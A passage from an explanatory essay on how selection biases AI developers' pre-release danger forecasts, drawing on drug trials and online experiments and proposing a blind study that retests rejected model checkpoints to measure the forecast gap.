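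The gap also varies less than the average error among candidates that passed. With no shared error, the average underestimate for those candidates grows from 1.0 to 5.5 points as the pool's average rises from 40 to 60, while the gap stays between 5.7 and 6.5.

### Drug trials and online experiments

Some organizations routinely measure results again after deciding to proceed. A drug company usually tries a drug on a fairly small group of patients in a phase 2 trial, and if the results look good, it tests the drug on a larger group in phase 3. The phase 3 result played no part in choosing the drug, so a drop between the two trials can show how much selection exaggerated the original result. The comparison is imperfect because the trials may also differ in patients, doses or measures of success.

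The drop could be large. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* estimates that a typical significant trial exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9, in which case an exact repeat would find an effect about a third as large on average. That estimate is for randomized trials in general, not specifically for trials of drugs promoted from phase 2 to phase 3.

Companies that run online experiments can check many decisions at once by keeping a random group of customers on the old version of a website. Suppose a company launches ten changes that each seemed to raise sales by 1% when tested. If customers with all ten changes buy only 6% more than the group on the old version, about 40% of the expected gain is missing. Some of the shortfall may be due to selection, and some to changes that overlap or stop working once the novelty wears off.

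An AI developer can't correct its own forecasts by a percentage taken from one of these fields, because the right correction depends on how much the options really differ. Berman and colleagues describe companies that test new ideas against a web page they have already optimized, where most ideas will probably make no difference. If the true spread is only 2 points and the error is 6, 90% of the winner's apparent advantage over the average option is error. With the spread of 8 points in the worked example, the figure is 36%. Checkpoints from one training run may also differ little, while models from different generations probably differ more.

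Drug companies also know little about the promising drugs they wrongly abandon, because a drug that does badly in phase 2 seldom gets a phase 3 trial. But they can observe whether patients recover, while an AI developer has to rely on another test of the model, which can miss the same abilities as the previous one.

### A study that would measure the effect

A developer could measure the optimizer's curse in its own decisions without releasing anything dangerous. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a short post about OpenAI's method, argues that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards". To measure selection, the scorecards would also have to include models that the developer didn't release. The study could work like this:

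1. Before each decision, register a forecast of danger for every candidate with an outside organization, including candidates that the developer expects to reject. Each forecast should come with a range and a description of the method.
2. Make the decision as usual, and record everything that influenced it besides the forecast.
3. Keep the rejected checkpoints in secure storage, and choose some of them at random for later testing.
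4. Test these alongside the approved candidates on fresh items, with equal effort at elicitation. The testers shouldn't know which candidates passed, because they might try harder to find problems in a model that the company had rejected.
5. Calculate forecast minus result for each candidate, and compare the averages on the two sides of the gate.

The random choice should cover all the rejected checkpoints, not just the borderline ones. In the worked example, candidates with forecasts of 49 and 51 have nearly the same expected error, so testing only those close to the threshold would miss most of the gap. If the developer tests some kinds of checkpoint more often than others, it can correct for this by weighting the results, so that a checkpoint with a one-in-ten chance of being chosen counts ten times.

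With a pool average of 50 and perfect later tests, about 14 independent candidates on each side would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the 5.7-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. An independent error of 3 points in the later tests would raise the number to 18, and an error of 6 points would raise it to 31. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so a developer would need candidates from many runs, or several developers would have to combine their results.

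The later tests must also avoid repeating the mistakes in the forecasts. Suppose half of the variance in forecast error comes from tools that suit some candidates better than others, and the later tests use the same tools. The measured gap would then be only 2.9 points, half the real gap. Testers should use different items and elicitation methods from those used in the forecasts, preferably with help from people who had no part in the forecasts.

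Williams and colleagues' experience shows why every version of a forecast should stay on record. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, then improved their method and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they found they had entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better by comparison. They published scores for the original, updated and corrected versions, so readers can see how much each change mattered.

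Canceled training runs are harder to study than rejected checkpoints. Training a model that the developer expects to be too dangerous, only to check a forecast, would defeat the purpose of the gate. The developer could instead check its forecasts against runs that it postponed and later carried out with better safeguards, but those runs may differ from the ones it canceled permanently. A study of checkpoints would give the cleanest measurement of the selection effect. The developer would still have to estimate how much larger its errors are when it forecasts the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.
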